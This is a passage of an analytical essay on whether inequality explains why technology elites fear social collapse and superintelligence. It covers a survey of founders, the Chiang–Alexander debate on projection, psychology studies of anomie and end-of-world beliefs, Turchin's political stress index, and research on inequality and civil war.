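The best evidence on whether technology founders hold such views is a survey by David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019) reports the responses of more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies, as well as political donors and members of the public. The founders tended to support redistribution, liberal social policies and free trade, but opposed regulation of business, including rules that protect workers. This combination was rare among other economic elites.

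These answers are evidence against the view that founders as a group refuse to pay for the society around them. They also conflict with Johnson's complaint that the wealthy are not open enough to redistributive taxes, although he was speaking mostly of hedge-fund managers. The survey still gives Rushkoff some support. Regulation might prevent many of the harms he describes, and founders preferred to compensate the losers while leaving business practices alone. They could also support a tax in the survey without having to pay it.

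The survey dates from Donald Trump's first term, before Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen backed him in 2024 and several technology chief executives attended his second inauguration. But a few famous billionaires may never have resembled the hundreds of less famous founders in the survey, so their support for Trump doesn't show that the typical founder also shifted toward him.

The campaign for a California tax on billionaires is a harder test of support for redistribution than a questionnaire because the respondents would have to pay. Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in January 2026 that he was perfectly fine with the proposal, while Thiel has talked of leaving the state. There are also other forms of redistribution, and Il Post notes that AI entrepreneurs spent years trying to calm worries about their technology by proposing a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A founder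 could favour a basic income but oppose a tax on his own shares, perhaps out of self-interest or because shares in a private company are hard to value and sell.

### Projection

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang applied the criticism of capitalism directly to fear of superintelligence. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) began with Musk's variant of the paperclip story, in which a strawberry-picking AI destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI resembled a technology start-up, which also tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors while ignoring the consequences.

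The comparison relies on the psychological idea of projection, in which people attribute their own unacknowledged traits to someone else. In Chiang's account, markets reward executives for letting the market decide what is good instead of judging for themselves, and the executives come to regard unlimited pursuit of a goal as normal. When they imagine a machine more intelligent than themselves, they assume it will behave the same way, and they are horrified. Chiang pointed out that a superintelligence could as easily be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends its time proving theorems nobody understands. He thought Silicon Valley's choice of a ruthless monopolist needed explaining.

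The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and hypothetical superintelligences resemble each other, but argued that this is because both optimise for a goal narrower than the full range of human values. A company can employ thousands of people who know that friendship matters and still have no incentive to act on that knowledge. If he is right, people can notice the resemblance without having an unconscious motive.

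Alexander also showed how easily one can invent a projection. Nuclear chain reactions are real, but a critic could still claim that physicists believed in them because they were living in one. Enrico Fermi's discoveries led to Leo Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt, which led to a weapons project, which led to the destruction of two Japanese cities.

Alexander's more damaging objection is that the fear began outside Silicon Valley. The modern theory came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander believed was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the Silicon Valley tycoons did. None of the four was running a start-up and trying to crush its competitors. Projection might still explain why the theory persuaded Musk, but that is a much smaller claim than Chiang's.

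Chiang's own remarks about Mark Zuckerberg also count against the idea that running a company that grows without restraint leads people to imagine ruthless machines. Chiang considered the suspicion that technology companies spread fear of AI to distract people from their business practices. He rejected it because Zuckerberg, who would gain most from a distraction, was "pretty complacent about AI". That is a reasonable argument that those who do worry are sincere. But Facebook is one of Chiang's main examples of unrestrained growth, so if the idea were right, Zuckerberg should be among the most frightened.

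Chiang later made two other arguments, neither of which depends on projection. On the Ezra Klein Show, in remarks that *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* reproduces, he said that most fears about AI are really fears of how capitalism will use the technology against people. That describes a worker's fear of losing her job to a machine, but not the fear of Yudkowsky, who expects the machine to kill its owners too. In *The New Yorker*, Chiang argued against the idea that AI programs could go on designing better versions of themselves without end. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes him as finding an "intelligence explosion" less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. This argument is about AI itself, so its strength doesn't depend on what people in Silicon Valley are like.

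### Unequal exposure

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society* (1986) that modern industry creates dangers that cross class boundaries. "Poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", he wrote. He also described a boomerang effect, in which the dangers eventually reach the people who profit from producing them.

Dean Curran, whose book on risk and inequality LSE (2017) reviewed, puts more weight on class. His term "risk-class" describes how wealth determines who can live and work away from a danger and who suffers most from it. Applied to AI, the argument would be that when a company releases a risky product, its owners receive the profits, while the harm falls mainly on people who cannot afford to move, retrain or go without work for a year. The owners would have less reason to stop because they can avoid most of the harm.

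Unequal exposure explains recklessness better than it explains fear. If wealth protects the owners of AI companies, they should be calmer than everyone else. A billionaire's bunker fits this explanation only if we add that the people who bear the harm will come after him, which is Levchin's idea, or that the protection is unreliable, which is Beck's. The strongest evidence against the explanation would be rich people taking a risk they can't escape, such as building a superintelligence while believing that it may kill everyone.

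People might take such a risk partly because of the race between companies that Coxon described. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable*, compares this race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He wants governments to curb the concentration of wealth in large technology companies. But he is writing about what makes AI dangerous, not why people fear it. Someone could accept his whole argument and also think that the researchers are afraid because they understand their situation correctly.

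### Did the fear follow political events?

If political anxiety drives the preparations, they should increase after alarming political events. The available figures are poor, and few concern the technology industry in particular.

The preparations began before Trump. Thiel applied for New Zealand citizenship in January 2011, and Johnson spoke in Davos five months before Trump announced that he was running. Osnos told Fresh Air that American survivalism began with the oil shock and inflation of the 1970s, then gained energy when Ronald Reagan described government as the problem, and again after the failed response to Hurricane Katrina. A start in the 1970s counts against inequality as the cause, because the American income gap was then close to its narrowest of the century. But early survivalists weren't technology billionaires, and the two groups may have had different reasons for preparing.

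Osnos reported in *The New Yorker* that 13,401 Americans registered with New Zealand's immigration authorities in the week after Trump's 2016 election victory, more than 17 times the usual rate. Registration was only the first official step towards applying for residence and took little effort, and most of those people were presumably not rich. Osnos also reported that foreigners bought nearly 1,400 square miles of New Zealand land in the first ten months of 2016, more than four times as much as in the same period of 2015. The election result can't have caused those purchases, because they all came before the vote, although the campaign might have caused some. The figure also covers foreign buyers of every nationality, whatever their purpose.

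The evidence about the pandemic is mainly anecdotal. Rushkoff decided to write his book at the height of the pandemic, after noticing that he and other comfortable people were living in private bubbles with deliveries and video doorbells. He told WBUR that they were copying the billionaires on a smaller scale. The pandemic also exposed a flaw in the plan to flee to New Zealand, which closed its border in March 2020 to almost everyone except citizens and residents. An American who owned a farm there but had no right of residence could not get in. That gave worried people a good reason to want a second passport, but a rise in applications afterwards wouldn't show that they had become more afraid, because they might only have learned that owning a house there didn't guarantee entry.

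Changes in visa rules also make later figures hard to interpret. In April 2025 New Zealand relaxed the requirements for its investor visa. It received more applications in the following three months than in the previous two and a half years, and Americans were the largest group. Trump had returned to office that January, so politics, the easier rules, or both could explain the increase. Comparing Americans with applicants from countries that had no such election would help separate these effects.

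The proposed California tax gives rich people a reason to move that has nothing to do with collapse. It would apply to billionaires who were living in the state on 1 January 2026. A billionaire who left just before that date was probably avoiding the tax, and moving to Nevada would have been enough to do that. Thiel bought his house in Buenos Aires in 2026, too late to escape this tax. He may have feared another one, and the other reported motives remain possible, but not every departure from California should be counted as a sign of dread.

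The only evidence from the midterm elections of November 2026 is Ron Hubbard's claim about his bunker sales. He sells to the general public, and he benefits from saying that business is good. Still, Hubbard and the friend who called Justin Kan in 2016 were both alarmed by an election result they disliked, despite their opposite politics. Inequality could hardly have risen much in the week of either election, so it can't by itself explain a sudden increase in fear. It may still make losing an election seem more dangerous, but two anecdotes and a sales claim can't establish that.

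### Why these accounts fit unrest better than extinction

Johnson, Levchin and Rushkoff all describe people who expect to survive. An owner who worries about guards, food and angry crowds is imagining a world where other people are still alive, not one in which an AI has killed everyone.

People who do expect extinction seem to prepare differently. Business Insider asked six AI safety specialists how their forecasts had affected their savings, and the Greek newspaper Imera (2026) summarised the answers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of extinction within a century at 99.9% unless AI development changes radically. He still pays as much as he can into his pension because he doesn't want to be poor if humanity survives. David Krueger, who runs the organisation Evitable, puts the chance above 50%, possibly within five years. He has decided not to have children, does not plan for retirement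 and says he gave up huge financial incentives to work on the problem.

Six people are too few to represent the field, but inequality does not explain Krueger's choices well. He turned down the chance to become much richer, and fear of the poor would not require him to remain childless. Of the four proposals, only Chiang's was meant to explain fear of a superintelligence, and it does not easily account for the people who thought of the danger before Silicon Valley did.

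AI could also contribute to a breakdown that people survive. Futurism's *Just in Case* mentions misinformation and destructive relationships with chatbots, neither of which requires superintelligence. A person can also prepare for job losses while worrying about extinction. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, told Business Insider that he sees a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe or extinction in the coming decades. He has increased his savings because he thinks AI may eliminate many jobs and make his future income uncertain. He keeps about half of his portfolio in broad stock-market indices and has invested heavily in companies that supply computing power and memory chips for AI.

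## Does inequality make people expect society to break down?

Johnson and Levchin blamed the income gap for the fears of their rich acquaintances. Psychologists have tested a similar idea on thousands of people, mostly students and ordinary members of the public. They propose that people who see a wide gap between rich and poor lose trust in one another and in their leaders, and conclude that their society is breaking down. The studies support this fairly well for perceived inequality, but much less well for inequality as economists measure it. None of them examined the very rich separately, and most measured what people think of society today rather than whether they expect it to collapse.

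### Anomie and how psychologists measure it

Anomie is the perception that a society's moral fabric and leadership are breaking down. The sociologist Émile Durkheim used the term in 1897 for a disordered society that gives its members little moral guidance. Later researchers often measured anomie by its supposed effects, such as loneliness or the suicide rate, which made it hard to test whether anomie causes them. *Revisiting the Measurement of Anomie* (Teymoori, Jetten and colleagues, 2016) therefore introduced the Perception of Anomie Scale, a questionnaire about society itself.

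The scale has 12 statements, which the team selected from 32 after trying them on 199 Australian students. Six concern the social fabric, for example "People do not know who they can trust and rely on". The other six concern leadership, for example "The government is legitimate". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers reverse the scores for favourable statements, so someone who strongly disagrees that the government is legitimate gets a 7. They then average the scores.

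Teymoori and colleagues expect distrust of leaders and distrust of other people to reinforce each other. People who think their leaders ignore them feel like outsiders and trust their fellow citizens less. People who don't trust one another then struggle to choose leaders who represent them all.

None of the 12 statements mentions the future, so someone could get the highest possible score without expecting society to collapse. But anomie and gloomy expectations do tend to go together. In a survey of 285 Americans, anomie had a correlation of 0.59 with a sense that Americans are helpless and hopeless, and of 0.35 with a general tendency to expect bad outcomes. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

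Teymoori and colleagues also gave the scale to 6,112 students in 28 countries in 2014 and early 2015. Average scores ranged from 3.57 in Switzerland to 5.15 in Pakistan. The students from Northern California, the home of Silicon Valley, averaged 4.40, lower than those in Italy, Spain and France.

Anomie was higher in countries with more inequality in health, education and income, with a correlation of 0.56. But it was more strongly correlated with national income per person (−0.75) and freedom from corruption (−0.76), being lower in richer and less corrupt countries. These conditions overlap too much to separate, so the researchers tested them one at a time. Students in unequal countries may therefore have thought society was breaking down because their countries were poor or corrupt, rather than because they were unequal.

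### Actual and perceived inequality

*Our Country Needs a Strong Leader Right Now* (Sprong, Jetten and colleagues, 2019) used the same 6,112 students to test more directly whether inequality makes people wish for a strong leader, and whether anomie is the reason.

They measured inequality in two ways. The first was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.63 in these countries. For the second, they asked each student to imagine 100 fellow citizens and say how many were very poor, poor, average, wealthy or very wealthy, and calculated a similar index of perceived inequality from the answers.

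Students in countries with a higher Gini coefficient wished more for a strong leader, but anomie did not explain this link. These students did not report significantly more anomie once the researchers had controlled for national income, democracy, the murder rate, and the students' politics and gender. The estimated coefficient was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.60 to 2.28. On that estimate, anomie would be about 0.12 points higher on the seven-point scale in the most unequal country than in the most equal one, but the interval ranges from 0.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. With so few countries, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

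Perceived inequality predicted anomie. A student who saw as much inequality as anyone in the sample would score about 0.8 points higher on anomie than one who saw none. But perceived inequality, political orientation and gender together explained only about 4% of the variation in anomie among individuals.

The students' perceptions were also only weakly related to the actual income distribution, with the two measures of inequality sharing about 12% of their variation. Sprong and colleagues then repeated the analysis with differences between countries removed, which made them more confident that such differences had not produced the result. But the Gini coefficient is the same for all students in a country, so something else must lead some of them to see more inequality than others do. It could be their neighbourhood or their family's income. It could also be pessimism, since a pessimistic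 student may think more people are poor and also trust politicians less. In that case, pessimism would make students perceive more inequality, rather than the other way round.

The team's 2017 survey of 515 Australians has the same problem, although it included people aged 19 to 80. Perceived inequality correlated at 0.27 with anomie after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, income and politics. Anomie correlated at 0.33 with the wish for a strong leader, including one who would break rules or challenge democratic values. Controlling for income removes any average difference between richer and poorer respondents, but it doesn't show whether perceived inequality and anomie are as closely linked among the rich as among everyone else.

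### Life in Bimboola

To test whether inequality causes anomie, Sprong and colleagues ran two online experiments about an imaginary country called Bimboola. Every participant joined its middle-income group, with 40,000 Bimboolean coins a year, and chose a house, a vehicle and a holiday that this group could afford. The researchers randomly varied how the other two groups lived.

| | Poorest group earns | Participant earns | Richest group earns |
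|---|---|---|---|
| Low inequality | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| High inequality | 3,000 | 40,000 | 77,000 |

Participants in the unequal version saw mansions and sports cars they could not buy, and substandard houses and damaged motorcycles for the poor. They then answered the anomie questions about Bimboola.

Inequality greatly increased anomie. Among 96 Australian students, it averaged 4.64 in the unequal country and 3.58 in the more equal one, a difference of 1.23 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The team suspected that this sample was too small, so it published a plan for a second experiment and then ran it with 296 Americans. The difference grew to 2.12 standard deviations. In both experiments, participants in the unequal country also wished more for a strong leader.

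Pessimism can't explain these results, because participants were randomly assigned the country they saw. But the experiments may exaggerate the effect of inequality in real life. When participants judged whether Bimboola's government worked for the people's welfare, they knew almost nothing about the country except how its income was distributed. An American who answers the same question about the United States can also consider crime, elections, schools and how the neighbours behave.

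The experiments also mixed inequality with poverty. The poorest Bimbooleans earned a tenth as much in the unequal version as in the equal one, and participants might reasonably conclude that a government has failed if it lets people live on 3,000 coins. They might react to that poverty in the same way even if nobody in Bimboola were rich. Changing only the richest group's income would separate the two effects. It would also be closer to the complaint about Silicon Valley, which is mainly about fortunes at the top.

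### Conspiracy theories and strong leaders

Inequality has also been linked to belief in conspiracy theories. Bruno Salvador Casara, Caterina Suitner and Jolanda Jetten analyzed three international datasets covering 25, 18 and 20 countries, and in each one conspiracy beliefs were more common in countries with a higher Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Dolan (2022) reports in *Study finds economic inequality promotes belief in conspiracy theories* that the team also ran four experiments with 543 people in total. Participants who imagined living in a very unequal society were more likely to endorse conspiracy beliefs, and anomie, the perception that society is breaking down, appeared to be part of the reason. The researchers think that people with this perception look for meaning and control, which a conspiracy theory seems to offer.

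A doom narrative might offer some of the same comfort, because it also turns scattered bad news into a single story. But the study didn't test that, and a person can believe officials lied about Princess Diana's death without expecting society to collapse.

These results are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be. Jetten co-wrote the papers on the anomie scale, strong leaders and conspiracies. The conspiracy study included a survey of 515 Australians who did the same task with 100 imaginary citizens, so it may well have used the same respondents as the study of strong leaders. If a different team found the same effect with its own methods, that would add more confidence than another experiment from this group.

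Jasper Neerdaels and colleagues tested how anomie affects people's political views. Dolan (2025), in *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows*, describes their three experiments with 846 Americans. In one, some participants read about a future United States with eroding morals, ineffective leaders and declining cohesion. Others read about a cooperative, well-governed future United States or about architecture. Those who read about the breakdown felt more politically powerless and were more supportive of authoritarian government. In the other two experiments, a sense of powerlessness made people more uncertain about politics, and uncertainty made them favour a strong leader more. A 2006 survey of 1,504 Germans was consistent with this sequence.

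Neerdaels and colleagues manipulated anomie, not inequality, so their results don't show what causes anomie. They do show that a forecast of social breakdown, which resembles a short doom narrative, can change political attitudes at least briefly. The sequence also seems to describe the technology elite poorly. An ordinary voter may well feel powerless when institutions fail, but the executives who are preparing for an AI disaster by educating Congress have more political influence than almost anyone.

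### Who expects the world to end?

The studies of anomie did not measure the belief most relevant here, that the end is coming. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan and gave the questionnaire to 1,409 Americans. The participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people without a religion.

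Of the people surveyed, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, according to Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In*. The national share may be different, because the researchers recruited people in order to compare religious groups, including small ones. Muslims, one of the smaller groups, had the highest average scores on the questionnaire, as StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports.

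Other surveys give quite different figures. ChurchLeaders' *Most Don't Expect Doomsday Any Time Soon* describes an earlier LifeWay Research survey of 1,600 people, in which only 11% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The Pew Research Center found that 47% of American Christians and 23% of people with no religious affiliation think we are "living in the end times", but someone can believe that and still expect the end to come after their own death. The belief that the world will end within one's lifetime may have become more common since the LifeWay survey, but differences in sampling and answer options could also explain much of the gap.

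The participants also meant different things by the end of the world. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, some mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others mean the destruction of the Earth by something like a comet. The 28.9% therefore includes both people who expect societal collapse and people who expect extinction, and it also includes some who look forward to a utopia.

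The questionnaire does separate other parts of the belief, using 25 items on five dimensions. Each dimension related differently to support for three extreme actions against global risks: spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

| Dimension | What it measures | Support for extreme action among high scorers |
|---|---|---|
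| Closeness | how soon the end will come | higher |
| Human causes | whether people will bring it about | higher |
| Divine causes | whether God or another supernatural force will | lower |
| Personal control | how much influence one has over the end | higher |
| Emotional tone | whether the end will be good | higher |

Most of these results make sense. Someone who thinks people are about to destroy the world has a reason to stop them, while someone who expects God to end it may think prevention is futile or wrong. The last row puzzled the researchers, since people who welcome the end seem to have little reason to prevent it. Perhaps some participants liked the idea of overthrowing the social order for its own sake. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential*, reports that the patterns remained when the team controlled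 for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

People who warn that AI will escape control are describing a catastrophe caused by humans, and many of them also think the end may be close. On this evidence, they should be unusually willing to support drastic measures. But each participant answered about one of five randomly assigned categories of risk, so only about 280 people would have answered about technology, and that category included disinformation as well as AI.

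People who endorse martial law in a survey may not act on that view either, since even voting takes more effort than answering a questionnaire. A study that the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies published on its blog found that people with an "apocalyptic mindset" about society's future were less motivated to vote and took part less in other political activities.

### Does money make people more or less fearful?

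Felton quotes Billet's paper as saying that socioeconomic status explained less than 6% of the variation in beliefs about the end of the world, about the same as political orientation. That corresponds to a correlation below about 0.25, so knowing people's income and education would help little in guessing whether they expect the end. Billet's remark in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that age, socioeconomic status and other factors play "important roles" in these beliefs can suggest a stronger link than the paper reports.

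The LifeWay survey suggests that people with higher incomes are less likely to expect the end in their lifetime. This pattern may not extend to billionaires, because a general survey of 1,600 people will include hardly any of them, and they have more to lose from a revolt than someone with a good salary. Still, nothing in these surveys suggests that wealth itself makes people expect the end.

Socioeconomic status also differs from inequality, because status is one person's position in society and inequality is the distance between everyone's positions. A rich person and a poor person in the same city could both think the gap between them is dangerous, or both ignore it. Billet and colleagues' findings on status therefore neither support nor refute the claim that inequality makes people expect the end of the world.

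### From students to billionaires

The psychological research makes one part of Johnson and Levchin's explanation more plausible. The loss of trust and order that Osnos's interviewees feared is close to what the Perception of Anomie Scale measures, and the Bimboola experiments show that learning about a wide income gap can make people judge a society this way. Rich people are probably not completely immune to this effect.

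Rich people might react differently, however. The owner of a mansion in Bimboola might see the gap between mansions and slums as a fair reward for talent and feel no anomie. Or he might feel more than anyone, because he imagines the people in the slums coming for his house. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities because they placed every participant in the middle of Bimboola's society.

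Pessimism is also a serious rival explanation. An investor who already feels that the United States is in decline will notice the tents on the pavement in San Francisco, and the income gap gives him a respectable answer when a journalist asks why he bought a farm in New Zealand. Johnson's acquaintances may have correctly identified the cause of their fear, or they may have looked for reasons afterwards, and people can't always tell which they are doing.

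The research provides much less support for the idea that inequality explains the fear of superintelligence. None of these studies measured whether inequality makes people expect human extinction, and it is hard to see how distrust of politicians would lead someone to conclude that an AI will kill everyone. That distrust might make an AI researcher doubt that governments will regulate AI competently, which could raise their p(doom) somewhat, but they would still need another reason to think AI is dangerous.

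### A study that would help

A better test would compare technology founders with equally wealthy people from other industries and with ordinary citizens. This would be difficult but possible, since Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra persuaded more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies to answer their survey.

The researchers could first repeat the Bimboola experiment with two changes. They would randomly assign participants to the rich or middle group, and they would vary only the income of the rich, leaving the poor with 30,000 coins in every version. With 600 founders split equally between the two levels of inequality, they would have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.26 standard deviations. Sprong and colleagues found far larger effects, so finding no effect would be informative.

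An experiment about the participants' own country would matter more. In the United States, researchers could show a random half of participants accurate figures on the country's income gap and the other half unrelated figures. They would then ask everyone to estimate the probability that American society will collapse within 20 years and the probability that AI will cause human extinction in the same period. They should also ask about preparations such as refuges and foreign passports, because people may say they are worried and do nothing about it.

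Reading a few statistics once can't reproduce the effect of living beside visible poverty for years, so the team would also need to survey the same people every year. If people first perceived more inequality and later rated collapse as more likely, that would support Johnson's explanation. The reverse order would suggest that people become pessimistic first and then start to notice inequality.

If the figures on inequality made people think collapse was more likely but didn't change their estimate of the risk of extinction, inequality would help to explain the refuges but not the fear of AI. If both estimates rose equally, the figures might just have put people in a bad mood. The researchers could check this by also asking about a danger unrelated to income, such as an asteroid.

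## What does history show about inequality, unrest and expectations of the end?

An experiment about an imaginary country takes a few minutes, but a real country can stay unequal for generations. Research by historians and political scientists on these longer periods bears on whether inequality leads to unrest, and on whether inequality or unrest leads people to prophesy the end of the world. These questions are separate because unrest can occur without such prophecies, which can also appear in peaceful times.

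The evidence is too weak to support Johnson and Levchin's explanation. Inequality between ethnic groups seems to make civil war more likely, but a major study found no clear effect of inequality between individuals. Prophecies of doom seem to follow disaster and sudden loss more closely than they follow the income gap.

### Hardship, elites and the state

Structural-demographic theory attributes unrest to a combination of popular hardship, competition among elites and a weak state. Jack Goldstone proposed it in a 1991 book on early modern revolutions, and Peter Turchin, who came to history from ecology, turned it into equations. Both compare a revolution to an earthquake. Pressure builds slowly for decades until a small event releases it. Nobody could have predicted that a Tunisian fruit seller would set himself on fire and start the Arab Spring, so the theory is meant to measure only the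 pressure.

Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, describes how these pressures build. When there are more workers than jobs, wages grow more slowly than the economy. People who can't find work in the villages move to the cities, where they can organise more easily. If the population has been growing fast, an unusually large share of them will be in their twenties, when people are most easily radicalised.

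Low wages also make employers richer, and some clever or lucky commoners join them. The number of rich and ambitious people then grows faster than the number of powerful positions, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. People competing for these positions spend more on displaying their status and cooperate less. Some of those who fail turn against the system, becoming what Turchin calls counter-elites. A state with large debts and little public trust then struggles to contain the conflict.

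In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) call competition within the elite the most important cause of instability. They also argue that raising living standards won't end a period of unrest until elite overproduction has fallen too. If they are right, the poor whom Levchin's acquaintances fear are no greater a threat to a billionaire than frustrated lawyers with political ambitions.

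### The political stress index

Turchin combines the three sources of pressure in one number by multiplying them:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Each of the three is itself a product.

| Component | Quantities that Turchin multiplies |
|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | GDP per person divided by the typical worker's wage; the share of people living in cities; the share aged 20 to 29 |
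| Elite mobilisation potential | GDP per person divided by average elite income; the number of elites divided by the number of government posts |
| State fiscal distress | national debt divided by GDP; the share of people who distrust the state |

If all three components rise by 50%, the index rises to about 3.4 times its old value (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), whereas an average of the three would rise by only 50%. Turchin presents the multiplication as an assumption. It has the attractive consequence that the index stays low if any component is close to zero, so a solvent and trusted government could survive a good deal of hardship and ambition.

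But multiplying also magnifies small changes. If each of the seven quantities in the table rose by just 10%, the index would nearly double. A steep curve therefore doesn't show that anything in the country has changed dramatically. The index also has no level at which a revolution starts. A value of 3.4 means the calculated pressure is 3.4 times what it was, not that a revolution is 3.4 times as likely.

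The elite component is especially sensitive to the number of elites. In the version behind the American forecast, elites share whatever output remains after workers are paid. If the number of elites doubles and that remainder stays the same, each gets half the income and twice as many people compete for each government post, so the component quadruples.

This version calculates the number of elites from wages rather than counting them directly, assuming that low wages let more people rise into the elite. Wages therefore affect both the mass and elite components, so the index provides less independent evidence of elite overproduction than its name suggests. Turchin offers separate evidence in *Research Program*, where indicators of popular well-being and elite overproduction in the United States from 1780 to 2010 form near mirror images. The pattern is striking, but it comes from one country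 and a few long swings, so coincidence is harder to rule out than it would be with many countries.

### The forecast for 2020

In 2010 Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. According to TIME, his model put the boiling point around 2020. The forecast was bold because violent unrest in the main Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years.

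Turchin and Andrey Korotayev later checked the forecast against a database of political events. They counted peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots of more than 100. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and rose sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. The researchers finished the analysis in January 2020, using data up to 2018, so they couldn't have chosen their measures to fit the protests that followed the death of George Floyd that May.

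The forecast deserves credit for getting the direction right when the recent trend pointed the other way, but it is less clear that the theory's mechanism deserves that credit. Turchin had also noticed that American political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Anyone who added another fifty years would have reached 2020 without knowing anything about wages, elites or debt. Turchin and Korotayev kept this cycle out of their model and warn against forecasting by counting years, but both methods gave the same date, so the correct forecast can't show which was better. *USA Beware 2020*, a blog post written before the event, noted that Turchin had found the cycle in Roman and French history but not in Chinese history, and expressed only mildly increased worry.

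Turchin and Korotayev used demonstrations and riots as indicators of unrest because revolutions and purges are too rare in Western democracies to analyse. Riots dominated American unrest in the late 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. A peaceful march may show that people are angry but still expect their government to listen. The choice of indicators was sensible, but it means that they tested a forecast of more protest, which is far short of societal collapse.

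The similarity between the five countries is also hard to interpret. Researchers had built full models only for the United States and Britain, yet unrest rose in much the same way in France, Italy and Spain. Elite competition and hardship may have risen in all five at the same time, but a shared shock, such as the financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of social media, would produce the same pattern. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that countries in an interconnected world are not truly independent cases.

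An older worry is that the theory fits past events because it was derived from them. Turchin and Korotayev concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, since he had used some of the same data to build the theory. They reply that most of the twenty or so case studies, including those of the late Roman Republic and the Arab Spring in Egypt, came later and used new data.

In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) give less weight to the number of cases. They found 35 works mainly about structural-demographic theory, of which 16 applied it to a case and only two set out to test it. Most of the applications reported a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a bad one. One of the two tests was Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of Turchin's own forecast. The other, by Georgescu, found conditions that limit how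 well the theory applies to industrial societies, which are the ones that matter here.

Applying the index to a new country also takes judgement. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), who rebuilt it for Poland, write that direct data exist for some parts, but others need modelling, extrapolation or "an educated guess". Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos report that Stachowiak and Pasek also question the formula for the elite component.

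Even the theory's supporters don't claim that people can use it to decide when to leave the country. In *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown*, Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone write that forecasters still have trouble telling whether protests will fade or grow into a revolution, which a person deciding whether to fly to New Zealand would need to know.

### Which kind of inequality leads to civil war?

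Studies of civil war offer many more cases and don't depend on a single index. Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, examined 161 countries from 1960 to 1999. They divided the period into five-year episodes and compared those in which a civil war began with those that stayed peaceful. A conflict counted as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year in combat and each side suffered at least 5% of the deaths.

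They found almost no difference in income inequality, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.410 before wars and 0.406 in peaceful episodes. Land ownership was slightly more equal before wars. Neither measure was close to statistically significant when they controlled for other conditions. Average income differed far more, at $1,645 per person before wars and $4,219 in peaceful episodes.

Collier and Hoeffler concluded that rebellion depends more on opportunity than on grievance. They argued that angry groups exist in many societies but have the money, recruits and terrain to fight in only a few. In *Beyond greed and grievance*, Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009) extended the data to 2004 and again found little evidence that motives explain the risk of war.

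Data on income inequality were available for only 41 of the wars, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Collier and Hoeffler also acknowledge that low income can be a grievance for young men with no prospects, as well as making them cheap to recruit.

*Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) argues that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, misses important kinds of grievance. Two countries in which half the people earn $10,000 and half earn $30,000 would both have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, even if each of two ethnic groups were half rich and half poor in the first country, while one group were entirely rich and the other entirely poor in the second. The poor in the second country would already share a language, a territory and perhaps a political party, which would make it much easier for them to organise a rebellion.

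In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (2011), Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch tested whether inequality between ethnic groups is linked to civil war. They combined maps of where ethnic groups live with maps of economic output to estimate how rich each group was compared with its country's average, then looked for conflicts that began between 1991 and 2005.

Groups whose output per person was far above or below the average fought more often. Among groups of at least 500,000 people, those with twice or half the average output per person had an estimated 2.3 times the odds of entering a conflict in a given year, compared with similar groups at the average. Groups without a share of national power had about 3.2 times the odds of groups that had one. In Yugoslavia, for example, the Slovenes and Croats were much richer than average, and the Albanians of Kosovo were much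 poorer.

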